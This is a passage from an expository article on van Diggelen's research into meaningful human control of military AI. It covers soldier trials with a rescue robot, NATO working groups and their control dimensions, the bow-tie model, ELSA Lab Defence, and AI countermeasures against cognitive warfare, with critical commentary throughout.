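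Eight soldiers walked through the mission in virtual reality on a treadmill. Several considered meaningful human control important but did not want it to increase their workload, as it would if they had to approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers concluded that the next design should require less communication, and suggested achieving this through more prior control. The health professionals, by contrast, had wanted to make as many decisions as possible, even when they were already very busy. The two groups' tasks were too different to show whether the difference reflects the profession or the situation.

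The soldiers also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They could not always tell whether a robot they saw was their own or an enemy's. The researchers therefore added requirements to keep soldiers aware of the robot's location and activities.

A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop, where they went through the story and discussed which values were at stake. They wanted the robot to play a supporting role and people to remain responsible, especially when deciding which victims to treat first. One soldier would always put care before speed. Another accepted some danger to the soldiers for the sake of civilians, saying that troops who wanted to avoid all risk might as well have stayed at home.

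They also noticed practical problems. The robot's cameras were only about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it could miss victims a standing person would see. It could not arrest anyone, its noise could ruin a secret operation, and an enemy who spotted it would know that soldiers were nearby. The soldiers thought that trust would take time and would require training together with the robot.

This study did not compare patterns 5 and 6, or any others, because the researchers had not yet chosen one for the teams. They reported the soldiers' opinions but did not measure how often a soldier noticed a moral problem in time or made a better decision because of the robot. The robot had no weapons, so the researchers could learn little about control over weapons from the soldiers' experience.

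Combat would add fear, exhaustion and an enemy who tries to deceive the machine or cut its connection. A simulation can imitate some of this, but it contains only the surprises its designers have thought of. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) argues that, in weapons testing, realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, predictable systems will behave. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend laboratory tests for the more limited purpose of catching designs with moral risks before anyone uses them in the real world. A design that passes may still fail in combat, and an experiment with eight soldiers on a treadmill cannot show how often that would happen.

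## NATO groups and the Dutch defence ethics consortium

Van Diggelen also helped organise expert groups on human control over military AI. Such groups can pool their members' knowledge, agree on terms and decide what needs research. Their reports record informed opinion, but a method that experts recommend may still fail when soldiers use it.

Several of these groups belonged to the NATO Science and Technology Organization (STO). The STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* explains that NATO provides a forum for this kind of research, while the participating countries use their own resources. The STO's Human Factors and Medicine (HFM) panel oversaw the groups on meaningful human control.

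### The exploratory team and its six dimensions

The first group was HFM-ET-178, an exploratory team that tried to clarify terms such as "meaningful human control". According to van Diggelen's slides for the NATO seminar in June 2019, TNO took part along with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the British defence laboratory Dstl, Fraunhofer in Germany and the Swedish defence research agency FOI.

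The slides include a description of meaningful human control. People have it if they can make informed choices early enough to influence an AI system, either to achieve an effect they want or to prevent one they do not want. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, list the six dimensions that the team developed:

- freedom to choose between the possible courses of action
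- the ability to change the system's behaviour, in real time or in advance
- enough time to decide and intervene
- sufficient understanding of the situation
- sufficient understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do and what effects the environment will have

Each dimension is a matter of degree, and a design can improve one while worsening another. Prior control, for example, gives an operator more time to decide but less knowledge of the situation.

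Unlike van Diggelen's 2023 definition, which reserves all moral decisions for humans, the description covers any effect the user wants, so a commander who deliberately used a weapon unlawfully could still meet it. In earlier NATO work, Boardman and Butcher had distinguished meaningful control, which was about legal and ethical obligations, from effective control, which was about military performance. The description serves both aims, which probably made it easier for defence researchers to accept, but it needs a separate legal and ethical standard.

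Boardman and McNeish credit the description to a later group, HFM-330, but the same wording was on van Diggelen's slides in June 2019, several months before that group met.

### From the first meeting of HFM-330 to its report

HFM-330 was a task group, a type of group that studies a subject for longer than an exploratory team does. It held its first meeting near Paris in early 2020. Bundeswehr University Munich's *New NATO working group on controllability of intelligent systems* (2020) lists participants from the United States, Germany, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. They wanted to find out how a soldier who acts responsibly can control highly automated armed systems.

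Van Diggelen and Mark Draper of the US Air Force Research Laboratory co-chaired a related workshop, HFM-322, in Berlin from 25 to 27 October 2021. One recurring concern was a "semantic gap" between humans and AI systems. Van Diggelen's doctoral research had dealt with a similar problem between software agents.

Van Diggelen's biography for UNIDIR's *Human-AI teaming webinar* (2023) does not name the NATO groups he chaired. It is unconfirmed whether he chaired HFM-330 and which parts of its report he wrote.

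NATO released that report on 14 January 2026, almost six years after the first meeting. The report's introduction covers generative AI as well as older techniques, although ChatGPT did not exist when the group began. It also sorts human control by whether it is exercised in real time or in advance, by one person or several, and directly or indirectly. Van Diggelen's 2023 chapter makes similar distinctions. The report then discusses military scenarios, including one with an armed ground robot.

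The group identified 17 methods for securing meaningful human control. Nordic Defence Sector's summary of NATO's press release mentions design guidelines, measures of situational awareness and training for organisations. The group found no universal solution and recommended involving the various people concerned from early in development.

It also concluded that control needs attention throughout a system's life, as GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* reports. Boardman and McNeish, who built on four years of the group's work, explain what this could involve. Before deployment, developers choose training data that suit the system's purpose, and lawyers review the system. During an operation, commanders limit where and when it may act. Afterwards, investigators study failures and use the results to improve training.

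Boardman and McNeish agree with van Diggelen that prior control may sometimes be the only option, but add that such control is meaningful only if people have considered the moral and legal complications that could arise. This condition is hard to meet because planners can easily overlook a complication, as in van Diggelen's drone example.

The group hoped that its 17 methods would lead to research on practical solutions. The list gives an army options to consider, but no evidence that one works better than another. To compare them, researchers would need an accepted way to measure control. NATO STO called for "robust evaluation metrics" in its summary of a later symposium on human control in information warfare.

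### The holistic bow-tie model

The report also presents a "holistic bowtie model" of how the methods are connected. The book chapter *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) had described a model of the same name. Its co-authors included Van Diggelen, Draper and Boardman.

The model is a map shaped like a bow tie. It is cybernetic, meaning it deals with control and feedback. It starts from existing control systems and their history, and connects a small system, such as one person working with one AI system, to larger ones. These include combinations of systems, organisations, societies and the global environment.

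Flemisch and colleagues also relate control to ability, authority, responsibility, autonomy and accountability. An operator may have some of these without the others. For example, an operator who is responsible for a weapon but cannot stop it in time is in the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

The Goalkeeper gun is an example of why the larger systems matter. Its operator works within limits set by the navy, and the navy works within the law. Someone who examined only the operator's controls would miss much of what keeps the gun within acceptable limits.

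The model can also help people see how methods at different levels affect each other. Extra training, for instance, will help little if the screen does not show what the AI system is doing. Flemisch and colleagues hope that a better balance between local and global perspectives will improve how engineers design and evaluate such systems.

The model's breadth can help designers find connections they might have missed, but it also makes the model difficult to test, because almost any failure of control would fit somewhere in a model that covers everything from one operator to the whole planet. Researchers would also need to know how strong the connections are to predict which change would give the operator more control.

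### ELSA Lab Defence

Van Diggelen led a Dutch consortium that aimed to turn general principles into advice on particular military systems. Researchers have used the term ELSA (ethical, legal and societal aspects) since 1988, originally for work on the social effects of fields such as genomics.

The ELSA Lab Defence received funding from the Dutch Research Agenda in early 2022. The Asser Institute (2022), an international law centre and one of the lab's partners, reported that the funding round awarded just over 10.9 million euros in total. The lab shared this with other projects, and the size of its own grant is unconfirmed.

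TNO leads the project. The other partners in the 2022 announcement were:

- Delft University of Technology, Leiden University and The Hague University of Applied Sciences
- the Netherlands Defence Academy and the Ministry of Defence
- the Asser Institute, The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and Security Delta, a security network

The partners planned to develop a method for assessing military AI in repeated rounds of research, design, testing and revision. They would use realistic case studies to test whether their ideas were feasible, according to *Ethical, Legal and Societal Aspects of AI* (2023), a magazine from the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC). The Asser Institute would organise exercises, simulations and training for people in defence and policy, and The Hague University of Applied Sciences would survey public opinion every year.

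The magazine describes the case studies only in general terms. It does not name the military systems or give any results, so it is evidence of the lab's plans but not of how well the method works.

The lab aimed to become an independent body that would advise case by case, because the right answer depends on the circumstances and the technology keeps changing. However, the ministry that wants to use military AI also sits on the lab's advisory board, together with The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and Security Delta. According to NL AIC, the lab will have succeeded if its solutions are workable and effective and the board accepts them into practice. The board gives the lab access to people who know the armed forces, but an adviser whose success depends partly on the ministry's approval has a reason to avoid unwelcome advice. Outside reviewers could reduce this problem.

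UNIDIR listed van Diggelen as the consortium's leader in January 2023, but the magazine, published later that year, names Mark Neerincx as the contact. The leadership may have changed, but a contact person is not necessarily the leader.

The Asser Institute's *ELSA Lab Defence* gives June 2023 as the project's start and describes it in the present tense. The institute had announced in 2022 that projects in the funding round would run for five to six years, which would put the lab's end between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The lab was therefore probably still running in December 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether van Diggelen still led it or whether it had become an independent advisory body.

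### AI against cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to influence how people think and decide, for example through false stories on social media. In their April 2025 paper, van Diggelen and colleagues considered how a democracy could use AI to defend itself without harming its own citizens. They expected AI to let attackers produce and adapt messages on a scale that human defenders could not match.

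They modelled the conflict as two competing teams of people and AI systems. The attacking team is an "advanced persistent manipulator" (APM), a term Clint Watts introduced in 2019 for people and technology that carry out a long and sophisticated media campaign against a target. The defending team is a "counter-APM". The attackers can only post, share and like on social media, but the defenders can also influence a platform's rules or ban the platform.

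The example was a stabbing attack at a Sydney shopping centre on 13 April 2024. Social media accounts, including antisemitic and pro-Kremlin ones, falsely identified a university student as the attacker, and a television news channel repeated the claim. The student faced online abuse for about 14 hours. His name was mentioned 72,000 times, but many of the mentions were in posts that tried to correct the error. A filter that removed every post with the name would have removed the corrections too.

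In May 2024, ten experts in fields such as engineering, psychology, sociology and ethics met in Adelaide for two workshops. In the first they used sticky notes to collect the tasks each team would have to perform, starting with the attackers. The second was about ethics. Van Diggelen and colleagues then rated the risks. They considered the attackers' psychological manipulation an extreme risk, and divided the defenders' activities into two levels:

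| Risk | Defenders' activity | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| High | Detecting hostile messages and authors | Wrongly accusing people, especially in vulnerable groups |
| High | Removing messages, banning or punishing authors | Unjustly restricting free speech |
| High | Deterring attackers with the threat of a counterattack | Violating the laws of war |
| Medium | Slowing the spread of messages, rewarding helpful ones | Favouring some groups over others |
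| Medium | Teaching users to recognise disinformation | Manipulating them in the process |
| Medium | Gathering counter-intelligence | Invading privacy |
| Medium | Controlling access through regulation | Giving the regulator too much power |

Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend starting with education, rewards for good behaviour and measures that slow the spread of harmful messages. They advise removing content or banning users only when absolutely necessary. This is sensible, but it does not avoid high-risk activities completely. Defenders must detect a harmful message before they can slow its spread, and van Diggelen and colleagues rate detection as high risk. Of the three measures, general education depends least on detection.

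The rating of counterattacks is also open to question. The researchers call the attackers' manipulation an extreme risk partly because it targets a whole population, civilians and combatants alike. A counterattack of the same kind would do the same, but they give it a lower rating because its purpose is to deter an enemy. A defensive purpose may justify the risk to civilians, but it does not reduce it. The researchers acknowledge that such counterattacks are controversial. They use the laws of war only as a moral guide because those laws do not, strictly speaking, cover cognitive warfare yet.

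People would have to keep control over decisions that affect human values. AI could advise them, but they might accept its advice too easily, as many of the health professionals did in the 2021 triage experiment. The researchers therefore want explanations that encourage users to think critically about the advice instead of persuading them to follow it. Another option is a team in which people analyse some cases themselves and delegate others to AI.

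Citizens would also have to accept the people in charge. These could be officials of an elected government or leaders of online communities, and users could help decide how the AI behaves.

Van Diggelen and colleagues call their list of tasks far from complete and describe the ratings as initial ideas for discussion. They did not build a defence system or measure whether any countermeasure changed what people believed. They argue that doing nothing could be less ethical than using countermeasures carefully, but accept that the link between online manipulation and physical harm is indirect and debatable. The workshops could identify both kinds of harm but could not establish which is greater.

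### Three perspectives on AI

In a 2019 seminar talk, Van Diggelen placed this research within a wider view of AI. He contrasted the techno-centric perspective, which is about controlling a future superintelligence, with the human-centric perspective, which is about people already giving simple AI models too much power. His remedy was to use AI sparingly.

Van Diggelen's example was a system that assessed teachers in Washington, D.C. A teacher lost her job, along with 205 others, because of a low score. She suspected that her pupils' previous school had tampered with their test results, which would have made their later progress look worse. Nobody would explain the score to her, because the algorithm was complex and secret.

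From the collective perspective, AI inevitably disturbs the balance between autonomy and control when it enters a team, an organisation or society, so people have to notice and correct undesirable developments. This perspective is closest to van Diggelen's own research on teams, and the bow-tie model later applied a similar idea on a much larger scale.

The talk also included two opposing views on autonomous weapons. One was that battles are too fast for human involvement and that artificial ethics could make war more humane. The other was that only a ban could guarantee human control over individual attacks. Van Diggelen then turned to the NATO exploratory team and team design, which offer a way to keep some autonomy while deciding where people must intervene.

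Van Diggelen has written little about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual tasks as well as a person. The 2023 chapter omits it as too uncertain. The 2025 paper discusses "Alpha-persuade", a hypothetical program from the Center for Humane Technology that would learn to persuade people with superhuman skill, but this program would excel at only one task, and the paper makes no prediction about general AI. In April 2025, Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote that AI was poor at considering the broader context and had not reached the level of teamwork that people achieve. They recommended continuous monitoring because they expected both the technology and the threat to change.
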